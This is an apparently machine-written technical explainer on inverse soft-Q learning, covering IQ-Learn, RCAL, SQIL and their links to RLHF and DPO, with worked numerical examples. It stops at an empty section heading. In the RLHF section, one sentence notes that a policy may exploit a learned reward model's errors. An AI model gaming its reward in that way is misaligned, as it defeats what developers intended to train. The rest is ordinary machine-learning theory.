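# Inverse soft-Q learning and recovering rewards without a separate reward model

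## Imitation, rewards and entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

Imitation learning trains a program to carry out a task from recordings of an expert doing it. The recordings contain the situations the expert met and the actions they took, but no score for those actions. Some methods copy the actions. Others infer a reward, a number that measures how desirable each action is in each situation, and then train the program to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse soft-Q learning, which Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) introduced in *IQ-Learn*, fits a single function, the soft Q-function. This function determines how to act, and a short formula converts it into a reward without training a separate reward network.

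Like inverse soft-Q learning, direct preference optimization (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. Fine-tuning a language model on human preferences usually starts with training one, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip that stage. Comparing the two methods requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses rewards to train behaviour.

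### Markov decision processes and policies

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a self-driving car, the state might be the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and the action a steering angle.

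A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The ordinary goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right]$. With a discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

Every policy also has an occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

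$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the frequencies sum to one, though some definitions omit it. A policy's return is the sum of rewards weighted by these frequencies, divided by $(1-\gamma)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under any reward. Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by its sum over actions in that state recovers the policy. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) use this one-to-one match to treat imitation as making the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's.

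### Behavioral cloning and compounding errors

The simplest imitation method is behavioral cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's action in each demonstrated state. The learner maximises the average of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded state-action pairs. Behavioral cloning needs no reward or simulator, and it does not use the transition probabilities.

That last omission causes the method's best-known problem. If a cloned driving policy drifts a little towards the kerb, where a careful expert never drove, the demonstrations contain no example of how to steer back, so the next action is more likely to be wrong. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits, it can make up to $T^2\epsilon$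 mistakes over $T$ steps on the states it reaches itself. Roughly, the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, and it can spoil up to $T$ later ones. With an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, independent errors would give 0.1 expected mistakes, but the bound allows 10. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth.

Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learner's own policy, asks the expert what to do in the states it reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. The extra cost then grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This growth is linear in $T$ when experts can recover quickly, because $u$ is then small, but DAgger has no advantage when they can't. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can do better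 than quadratic growth, even if it may query the expert during training.

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give a more favourable analysis of cloning with the logarithmic loss, the one most people use in practice. Assuming that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's policy, they show that the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with the horizon for a deterministic expert and a learner that shares parameters across time steps. The quadratic rate returns if each time step has separate parameters or, in the worst case, if the expert is stochastic. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not widen with the horizon once they had put returns on a common scale. Compounding error is still the usual reason for wanting imitation methods that take account of the environment's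 dynamics, but it is a weaker reason than the 2010 bound suggests.

### Inferring a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or near-optimal. Ho and Ermon argue that IRL avoids the compounding errors of methods that fit one decision at a time, because it scores whole trajectories. The reward might also be useful beyond the demonstrations, since one can train a new policy on it.

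Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the classical algorithm as a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the reward.
2. Run reinforcement learning to find the best policy for that guess.
3. Compare what this policy does with what the expert does, and adjust the reward to favour whatever the expert does more often.
4. Return to step 2 until the reward settles.

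Step 2 takes the most computation because it is a complete reinforcement-learning problem that the outer loop has to solve again after every change to the reward. Ho and Ermon point out that many researchers judged IRL algorithms by the policies they produced, and ask why, in that case, anyone should spend computation on learning a reward (they use a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed).

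Another problem, which more computing cannot solve, is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Gleave and Toyer note that some differences between candidate rewards, such as scale, are harmless because they never affect the optimal policy. Others do affect it, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reach.

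### The entropy bonus

In a fully observed MDP there is always a deterministic optimal policy. That makes a poor model of a human expert, who will sometimes take a worse action, and a policy that gives such an action zero probability cannot account for the recording at all. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning deals with this by paying the policy for randomness. The entropy of a policy in a state, $H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$, is the average of $-\log\pi(a \mid s)$ over the actions the policy picks there. It is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The objective becomes

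$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\right],$$

where the temperature $\alpha$ sets the exchange rate between reward and entropy. Dividing the rewards by $\alpha$ has the same effect, so the formulas below take $\alpha = 1$. Every action now has some probability, and the model can treat an expert's lapses as random mistakes.

The soft Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward plus future policy entropy after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, state the three relations that hold at the optimum:

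$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

$$V(s) = \log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a)$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

The top line is the soft Bellman equation. $V$ is the soft value of a state, and it also normalises the action probabilities so that they sum to one.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives the last two lines by maximising $\sum_a q_a Q(s,a) + H(q)$ at a single state, over action probabilities $q_a$ that sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives $Q(s,a) - \log q_a - 1 - \eta = 0$, where $\eta$ is the multiplier for the constraint. So $q_a$ is proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$, and substituting this into the objective gives the log-sum-exp.

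If a state has two actions with soft Q-values 2 and 1, then $V = \log(e^2 + e^1) \approx 2.31$, and the policy picks the better action with probability $e^{2-2.31}$, about 73%. The soft value is slightly above the larger Q-value because it includes an entropy bonus, but the gap is never more than the logarithm of the number of actions. As the temperature falls to zero, the log-sum-exp approaches an ordinary maximum and the soft Bellman equation becomes the standard one.

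Solving these equations for a known reward is straightforward in principle. The procedure starts with any Q, computes $V$, updates Q with the soft Bellman equation, and repeats. Kang shows that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the procedure converges to a single answer. Each reward in a fixed environment therefore has exactly one optimal soft Q-function and one optimal policy. Inverse soft-Q learning uses the soft Bellman equation in the other direction, to compute the reward from Q.

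Rewards and Q-values are easy to confuse because both assign a number to a state-action pair, but the reward covers only one step, while Q also includes the value of what follows. An action that earns nothing itself but always leads to the two-action state above has a reward of 0 and, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a soft Q-value of $0.9 \times 2.31$, or about 2.08. In chess, a reward for winning could be zero on every move but the last, while the Q-values would separate good moves from bad from the opening onwards. Q also depends on the transition probabilities. If a corridor in a maze is blocked, the Q-values of moves leading to it change, even if the reward function stays the same.

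With the entropy bonus added, IRL takes the form

$$\max_r \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r] - \max_\pi \big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r] + H(\pi)\big)\Big),$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure and $H(\pi)$ is now the discounted entropy over the whole trajectory. The outer problem looks for a reward that ranks the expert above other policies, and the inner one finds the policy that does best under that reward. This is the loop from before in a single line.

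Econometricians have long used dynamic discrete choice models to infer people's preferences from their decisions. These models assume that a person always takes the best option, but that each option's payoff includes a random shock the researcher cannot see. Kang proves that, for one standard shock distribution, these models give the same Q-function and choice probabilities as the entropy bonus. Researchers therefore can't tell from records of states and actions whether the randomness comes from hidden shocks or from an entropy bonus.

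### Learning from human preferences

Fine-tuning a language model on preferences uses much of the same mathematics. The prompt $x$ serves as the state, and a whole response $y$ is usually treated as one action. The procedure is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and has three steps.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pre-trained model on good example responses. This is behavioral cloning with text.

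They then fit a reward model. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between such choices and rewards: the probability of preferring one option is the logistic function of the difference in rewards,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

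A difference of 1 in reward means people choose the better response about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means they do so about 88% of the time. Only differences matter, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the recorded pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs one number.

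The last step is reinforcement learning against that number. Developers adjust the policy $\pi$, here the language model itself, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model from the supervised step, which stays fixed. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets how strongly departures from the reference are penalised. Subtracting this penalty is the same as adding an entropy bonus and a reward for responses that are likely under the reference policy, so the method is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with a preference for staying close to the reference policy.

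Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues ran an early version of the procedure on GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), with people choosing the best of four continuations instead of the better of two. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the three steps to GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models. People preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

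The separate reward model, a function with its own parameters, scores each new response that reinforcement learning produces, because people cannot read them all. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million sampled responses, yet 5,000 human comparisons were enough for their tasks on writing style. The reward model generalised from those comparisons to text that no person had judged.

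The reward model can also generalise badly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The KL penalty partly serves to keep the policy near text on which the reward model is reliable. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons as the policy changed and retraining the reward model on them. On one summarisation task, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. The new comparisons made little difference on the style tasks.

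DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without first fitting a separate reward model. It still has an implicit reward, which is computed from the policy by a formula and has no parameters of its own. Rafailov and colleagues claim only to avoid "an explicit, standalone reward model", and their subtitle calls the language model itself "secretly a reward model". Later papers often describe DPO more broadly as needing no reward model; *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for instance, describes alignment "without training the reward model".

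Imitation learning researchers had spent years looking for a way to avoid learning a separate reward model before DPO did so. Ho and Ermon questioned the need to learn a reward in 2016, and IQ-Learn computed rewards from a Q-function in 2021. Stefano Ermon is an author of both papers and of the DPO paper. This raises the question of whether imitation learning already worked the way DPO does.

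## How a soft Q-function determines a reward

Moving one term across the soft Bellman equation gives the reward in terms of the soft Q-function:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a).$$

Garg and colleagues call this map from Q-functions to rewards the inverse soft Bellman operator, and note that earlier work on imitation used a similar one. The operator subtracts the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value, which leaves the reward for the current step.

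Recovering the reward from Q takes much less computation than solving for Q from the reward. Recovering the reward takes one subtraction per state-action pair. Solving for Q takes repeated passes, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ each pass may remove only a tenth of the remaining error, so cutting the error by a factor of 100 can take 44 passes.

### A two-state example

Take a task with $\gamma = 0.9$ and two states. In state 1, action a leads to state 2 and action b ends the episode. In state 2, actions c and d both end the episode. Suppose the Q-values are $Q(1,a) = 2$, $Q(1,b) = 1$, $Q(2,c) = \ln 3 \approx 1.099$ and $Q(2,d) = 0$.

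The soft value of state 2 is $\log(3 + 1) = 1.386$, and an episode that has ended is worth 0. The rewards follow:

| State | Action | Q-value | Probability of action | Discounted value of next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2 | 0.73 | 0.9 × 1.386 = 1.248 | 0.752 |
| 1 | b | 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | c | 1.099 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.099 |
| 2 | d | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The policy prefers a to b even though a has the lower immediate reward, because a leads to state 2 and b leads to no further state. Ranking the immediate rewards by the expert's choices would therefore put a and b in the wrong order in state 1. An agent with the same entropy bonus that considered only immediate reward would pick a 44% of the time. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted expert, because they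 make the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its reward.

The result also depends on the entropy bonus. State 2's value of 1.386 consists of 0.824 in expected reward and 0.562 in entropy. With an ordinary maximum in place of the log-sum-exp, state 2 would be worth 1.099 and the reward for a would be 1.011, slightly more than the reward for b. So the same Q-values can give either action the higher reward, depending on whether the model includes the entropy bonus.

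Another assumption is that an ended episode is worth 0. Garg and colleagues build this into their operator by dropping the next-state term whenever an episode ends. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) object that this can bias the learner towards ending or prolonging episodes. They treat the end as a state that the agent never leaves and that gives a reward $r_A$ at every step, so it is worth $r_A/(1-\gamma)$. In the example, $r_A = -0.1$ would make the end worth −1. Since $Q(1,b)$ is still 1, the reward for b would have to rise from 1 to 1.9 to make up for the worse ending. The reward for a would stay at 0.752.

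Al-Hafez and colleagues compared their operator with IQ-Learn's on a toy task in which a point mass had to reach a target area and the episode ended if it entered a forbidden one. The agent solved the task with their operator but did not reach the target consistently with IQ-Learn's, because the rewards recovered with IQ-Learn's operator penalised the forbidden area too little.

### The reward for a fixed policy

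The formula so far assumes that the agent follows the policy that is optimal for Q, which is $\pi_Q(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$. Garg and colleagues also define a version of the operator, written $\mathcal{T}^\pi$, for any fixed policy $\pi$. It turns Q into the reward

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s'), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

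Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the average Q-value of the actions that $\pi$ picks, plus the entropy of $\pi$ in that state. It is related to the log-sum-exp by

$$V^\pi(s) = V(s) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_Q(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so $V^\pi$ is at most $V$, and the two are equal only when $\pi$ matches $\pi_Q$. A mismatched policy therefore lowers the computed value of the next state and raises the computed reward for the current action. If the agent in the example chose c and d equally often, the value of state 2 would be 1.242 instead of 1.386, and the reward for a would be 0.882 instead of 0.752.

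When $\pi = \pi_Q$, the two versions of the operator give the same reward. Garg and colleagues prove that $\pi_Q$ is also the optimal policy for that reward, so one Q-function determines both a reward and its optimal policy.

### Why the map is one-to-one

Under both versions of the operator, every reward comes from exactly one Q-function. IQ-Learn depends on this because it searches over Q-functions instead of rewards and must not leave any reward out.

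For a fixed policy, the proof is a matrix inversion. List the Q-values of all state-action pairs as one long vector, and do the same for the rewards and for $\log\pi$, assuming that $\pi$ gives every action some probability. Let $P^\pi$ be the matrix whose entries give the probability of moving from one state-action pair to the next when the agent follows $\pi$. The definition of the operator becomes

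$$r - \log\pi = (I - \gamma P^\pi)(Q - \log\pi),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Q is recoverable from $r$ if $I - \gamma P^\pi$ has an inverse. Each row of $P^\pi$ sums to one, so multiplying a vector by $P^\pi$ replaces each entry with a weighted average of the entries and cannot make the largest one any larger. Multiplying by $\gamma P^\pi$ over and over therefore shrinks any vector towards zero, and the series $I + \gamma P^\pi + \gamma^2 (P^\pi)^2 + \dots$ converges. Multiplying this series by $I - \gamma P^\pi$ cancels every term except $I$, so the series is the inverse. Applying it gives

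$$Q = r + \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t (P^\pi)^t (r - \log\pi),$$

which is the reward now plus the discounted rewards and entropy to come, as in the original definition of the soft Q-function.

The proof needs $\gamma$ to be below 1. In a task that never ends, with $\gamma = 1$, adding 5 to every Q-value would add 5 to the value of every state. The two changes would cancel, so different Q-functions would give the same reward.

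Later papers have adapted this lemma. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) drops the entropy term, so the reward becomes $r = (I - \gamma P^\pi)Q$ and the inverse stays the same. *SequenceMatch* (2023) applies the operator to models that generate sequences one element at a time, and repeats the proof with an infinite matrix.

The matrix argument does not carry over to the optimal policy, because that policy changes with Q and the log-sum-exp is not linear. Garg and colleagues rely instead on the fact that each reward has exactly one optimal soft Q-function. This holds because the soft Bellman operator, which updates Q to $r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V]$, is a contraction: it brings any two Q-functions closer together. Kang proves this in a few steps:

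1. Suppose that two Q-functions differ by at most $\Delta$ at any state-action pair.
2. Each term $\exp Q(s,a)$ in one log-sum-exp is then between $e^{-\Delta}$ and $e^{\Delta}$ times the matching term in the other, and the same goes for the sums.
3. Taking logarithms, the two soft values differ by at most $\Delta$ in every state.
4. Averaging over next states cannot widen the gap, and the discount factor shrinks it to at most $\gamma\Delta$.

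If two different Q-functions both solved the equation, the update would leave both unchanged, but it would also have to bring them closer together, which is a contradiction. So the equation can have only one solution, and repeated updates converge to it by Banach's fixed-point theorem.

A one-to-one map can still magnify errors. By step 3, if every Q-value is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the rewards are within $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$. But Q-values are often far larger than rewards, so a small relative error in Q can become a large relative error in the reward. In an endless task that gives a reward of 1 per step with $\gamma = 0.99$, the Q-values are around 100 before counting any entropy, so a 1% error in a single Q-value is as large as the reward.

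### Transition probabilities and sampled next states

The average over next states requires the transition probabilities. Someone who has the rules of a board game can compute it exactly, but an imitation learner usually has only recordings. Each recorded step does include the next state, though, and Garg and colleagues use it to compute a reward for the single transition:

$$r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s').$$

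Averaging this over the possible next states gives $r(s,a)$. For an action that isn't in the recordings, the next state has to come from the environment or a learned model of its dynamics.

Suppose that action a in the example now leads to state 2 only half the time and otherwise ends the episode, while the Q-values stay the same. The single-transition reward is 0.752 when the agent reaches state 2 and 2 when the episode ends, for an average of 1.376. Reaching state 2 is the better outcome but gets the lower reward, because $Q(1,a)$ already averages over both outcomes and the formula subtracts more after the better one. A single-transition reward is therefore a poor measure of how well a particular step turned out.

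Changing the dynamics also changed the reward for a from 0.752 to 1.376, even though Q stayed the same. So a Q-function determines a reward only for a given environment. Cao and colleagues note that within one environment, letting the reward depend on the next state adds no generality, because one can replace that reward with its average over next states.

When the next state is certain, as when a language model appends a chosen word to a text, the single-transition reward is exact. When the next state is random, the single-transition reward is still correct on average, but Kang shows that squaring a residual built from one sampled next state adds, on average, $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V(s')$. In the modified example, the average of the squared single-transition rewards is 2.283, while the square of the true reward is 1.894.

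This matters for training because the most common version of IQ-Learn penalises the squared reward. The extra variance depends on Q, so it can change which Q-function training selects, and collecting more data does not remove it. Two independent next states sampled from the same state and action would remove it, but recordings rarely contain such pairs.

### Continuous actions need an explicit policy

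For a game with a handful of buttons, computing $V(s)$ means adding up one exponential per button. A robot arm that can apply any torque within a range has infinitely many actions, and the sum becomes an integral:

$$V(s) = \log\int \exp Q(s,a)\,da.$$

When Q is a neural network, this integral generally has no closed form. Haarnoja and colleagues estimate it by drawing actions from some distribution $q$, averaging $\exp(Q(s,a))/q(a)$ and taking the logarithm. Drawing actions uniformly works badly when an action has many components, since most draws land where $\exp Q$ is tiny, so they recommend drawing from the current policy. But sampling from that policy, which is proportional to $\exp Q$, is also intractable, so they train another network to produce approximate samples.

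For continuous actions, IQ-Learn also trains an explicit policy network. It estimates the value of the next state by drawing an action $a'$ from that policy and computing $Q(s',a') - \log\pi(a' \mid s')$, which applies the fixed-policy version of the operator. If the policy matches $\pi_Q$ exactly, every action gives the same number, so a single draw is enough. In state 2 of the example, action c gives $1.099 - \log 0.75$ and action d gives $0 - \log 0.25$, and both equal 1.386.

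In practice the policy network lags behind Q during training or cannot match its shape. For example, a network that outputs a single bell curve over torques cannot represent an expert who swerves left or right around an obstacle but never drives straight at it. Any mismatch lowers the estimated value of the next state on average, so the recovered reward is too high by $\gamma$ times the expected KL divergence there. Garg and colleagues limit this error by alternating between updates to Q and updates that move the policy towards $\pi_Q$. IQ-Learn therefore trains two networks instead of one for continuous actions, but neither is a reward model.

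### Every Q-function gives some reward

The formula gives a reward for any Q-function, even one unrelated to an expert. If every Q-value in the original example is 0, state 2 is worth $\log 2 = 0.693$, the reward for a is −0.624 and the other three rewards are 0. The matching policy picks every action with equal probability. The negative reward for a exactly cancels the discounted entropy bonus from state 2, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action in state 1. A neural network with random weights would also give a reward for which its own policy was optimal.

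Kang notes that Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation for its reward "by construction". With exact computation, a new policy trained on the recovered reward in the same environment would therefore reproduce the learner's behaviour whatever the Q-function, even if it were zero everywhere. This check can reveal a programming mistake or failed optimisation, but it can't show that the reward is the expert's.

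Any connection to the expert has to come from the demonstrations used to fit Q. Since $Q(s,a) = V(s) + \log\pi_Q(a \mid s)$, the reward can also take the form

$$r(s,a) = \log\pi_Q(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

The expert's choices give direct evidence only about $\log\pi_Q$. Cao and colleagues prove that even when the policy is known exactly, $V$ can be any function of the state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also derives this result.

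## Soft Q imitation learning and the regularised cloning behind it

Behavioural cloning fits only the expert's choices, so it does not determine the soft value of each state. For example, adding 100 to every Q-value in one state leaves the policy unchanged, but raises the implied reward of every action taken there by 100 and lowers that of an action that always leads there by $100\gamma$. The rewards implied by a cloned Q-function therefore depend largely on incidental details of training. A line of work that began several years before IQ-Learn addresses this by penalising large implied rewards while fitting the expert's actions.

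### Classifier scores as Q-values

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, started from imitation methods that treat each action as a class label. Such a classifier gives every action in a state a score $q(s,a)$, and the learner takes the action with the highest score. A large-margin classifier finds the scores by minimising

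$$J(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max_a\{q(s_i,a) + l(s_i,a_i,a)\} - q(s_i,a_i)\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is the expert's action and the margin $l$ is 0 for that action and 1 for every other. The loss in a state is zero only when the expert's action beats each alternative by at least 1.

An optimal Q-function also gives its highest value to the best action. Piot and colleagues therefore read the scores as Q-values and computed the reward they imply:

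$$R_q(s,a) = q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} q(s',a')\big].$$

This reward has the same form as the inverse soft Bellman operator, but with an ordinary maximum in place of the log-sum-exp, because the expert is assumed to always act optimally. The RCAL algorithm adds the average absolute value of this reward, weighted by $\lambda$, to $J$.

The penalty brings the environment's dynamics into the classifier. If a transition has an implied reward of 0, the action's score equals the discounted best score in the next state. Actions that lead towards high-scoring states then get high scores, even in states the expert never visited. Computing the penalty takes only a state, an action and the next state, so RCAL can also learn from transitions that no expert produced. Setting every score to 0 would remove the penalty, but the classifier would incur a loss equal to the full margin in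 every demonstrated state.

RCAL estimates the reward from one sampled next state per transition, so in a random environment its penalty, like IQ-Learn's, can also increase when the next state is unpredictable. With enough data, this penalty is at least as large as a penalty on the reward's true average over next states, so a function with a small penalty still has small implied rewards.

An absolute-value penalty favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. The motivation for such rewards came from an earlier comparison, Piot, Geist and Pietquin's *Learning from Demonstrations* (2013). In that comparison, plain classification worked well when the true reward was informative, and inverse reinforcement learning worked better when the reward was sparse, which is when planning ahead matters most.

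The 2014 experiments used a simulated car on a busy three-lane highway. The expert was rewarded for speed and punished for leaving the road and, more heavily, for collisions. With expert data alone, RCAL did better than the same classifier without the penalty. The inverse reinforcement learning baselines failed because the algorithm used to turn their rewards into policies did not converge on so little data. After Piot and colleagues added 100 ten-step recordings of random driving, RCAL did much better than the plain classifier and roughly matched SCIRL, one of the baselines. RCAL used 30 small decision trees, while SCIRL needed 3,645 features chosen in advance.

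On 100 randomly generated decision processes, RCAL again did slightly better than plain classification with expert data alone, and clearly better when it also had the random transitions. But exactly a tenth of the states in these tasks gave a reward, so the test suited a method that favours sparse rewards.

One can also train the classifier first and compute the reward afterwards. *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* describes CSI, an algorithm that applies the reversed Bellman equation to the scores of any such classifier and then fits a reward by regression. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a similar two-stage procedure for experts who follow the softmax policy. It estimates the policy by classification, then solves a linear equation for the rest by repeated regression. Both methods produce a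 fitted reward function, whereas RCAL uses the implied reward only as a penalty during training.

*Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states the relation in general terms. Piot and colleagues, who also developed RCAL, redefined the two problems so that the inverse Bellman operator, with an ordinary maximum, maps the solutions of one onto the solutions of the other, one to one. They concluded that the two approaches, which researchers often treated as opposites, are equivalent in this sense. In *IQ-Learn*, Garg and colleagues acknowledge this work as one of the earlier uses of an inverse Bellman operator.

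### Constant rewards in a replay buffer

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, turned penalised cloning into something that an ordinary reinforcement-learning program can run. Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL) uses soft Q-learning, which fits a Q-function to the soft Bellman equation using transitions from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The procedure is:

1. Fill the buffer with the expert's transitions and give each a reward of 1.
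2. Let the learner act, choosing actions with probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. Store its transitions with a reward of 0, even if it did exactly what the expert would have done.
3. Draw a batch from the buffer, half from the expert and half from the learner.
4. Adjust Q to reduce the squared soft Bellman error on the batch, then return to step 2.

For a set of transitions $\mathcal{D}$ and a constant reward $r$, the squared soft Bellman error is

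$$\delta^2(\mathcal{D}, r) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal{D}}\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma V(s')\big)^2,$$

and SQIL minimises

$$\delta^2(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{demo}}, 1) + \lambda_{\mathrm{samp}}\,\delta^2(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{samp}}, 0).$$

The weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{samp}}$, 1 by default, sets how much the learner's own transitions count. For continuous actions, the same rewards go into soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy network alongside Q.

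Soft Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from another agent's transitions. Because every batch includes expert transitions, the learner can find out that a demonstrated state is valuable without first reaching it by luck. The soft Bellman equation then passes that value back to states from which the learner can reach the demonstrated states.

Suppose a car has drifted onto the grass. Steering back leads to a demonstrated state with a soft value of 10, and driving on leads to a patch of grass with a soft value of 8. Both actions earn a reward of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, their Q-values are 9 and 7.2, so the policy steers back about 86% of the time, whereas a cloned policy has no training signal on the grass.

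Earlier algorithms also loaded demonstrations into the buffer, but they still needed the task's real reward. Reddy and colleagues say the idea of giving the demonstrations a positive reward came from a conversation about implanted memories in the film *Blade Runner*. They also cite two teams that developed imitation with constant rewards at about the same time, starting from different theory.

### From cloning to constant rewards

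The rewards of 1 and 0 look arbitrary, but they come out of the algebra of penalised cloning. Take a demonstrated transition and write $\hat r = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ for its implicit reward. The cloning loss is $-\log\pi(a \mid s) = V(s) - Q(s,a)$, and adding and subtracting $\gamma V(s')$ gives

$$V(s) - Q(s,a) = \big[V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big] - \hat r.$$

Regularised cloning adds a penalty on the implicit reward, as RCAL does. Reddy and colleagues square the reward instead of taking its absolute value, which makes the penalty smooth, and they estimate it from the demonstrations and the learner's own transitions because continuous states are impossible to enumerate. On a demonstrated transition, the terms in $\hat r$ are then

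$$-\hat r + \lambda\hat r^2 = \lambda\Big(\hat r - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\Big)^2 - \frac{1}{4\lambda}.$$

The last term is a constant and does not affect training. The rest is a squared soft Bellman error with a reward of $1/(2\lambda)$, which equals 1 when $\lambda = 1/2$. The two terms balance at this value because cloning raises the implicit reward of the expert's actions while the penalty pulls it towards 0. The learner's own transitions have no cloning term, so their loss is just the penalty, which is a squared soft Bellman error with a reward of 0. Other values of $\lambda$ rescale the reward, which in soft Q-learning amounts to changing the temperature.

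The bracket $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$ is still left over. The derivation sets $\gamma = 1$, so that when one adds up the brackets along an episode, each state's value cancels against the next and only $V(s_0) - V(s_T)$ survives. An ended episode is worth 0, which leaves the soft value of the starting state:

$$\text{regularised cloning} \;\propto\; \delta^2(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{demo}},1) + \lambda_{\mathrm{samp}}\,\delta^2(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{samp}},0) + V(s_0).$$

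SQIL leaves out $V(s_0)$, so the two methods solve similar but not identical problems. The mismatch is larger with a discount factor below 1, because the cancellation is incomplete and a fraction $1-\gamma$ of every later state's value remains. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an episode of 1,000 steps, these remainders add up to about ten times the average soft value.

*Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator* (2024) presents SQIL as behavioural cloning regularised by the squared soft Bellman error. This description leaves out a term that the experiments show matters.

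### Experiments from familiar and unfamiliar starts

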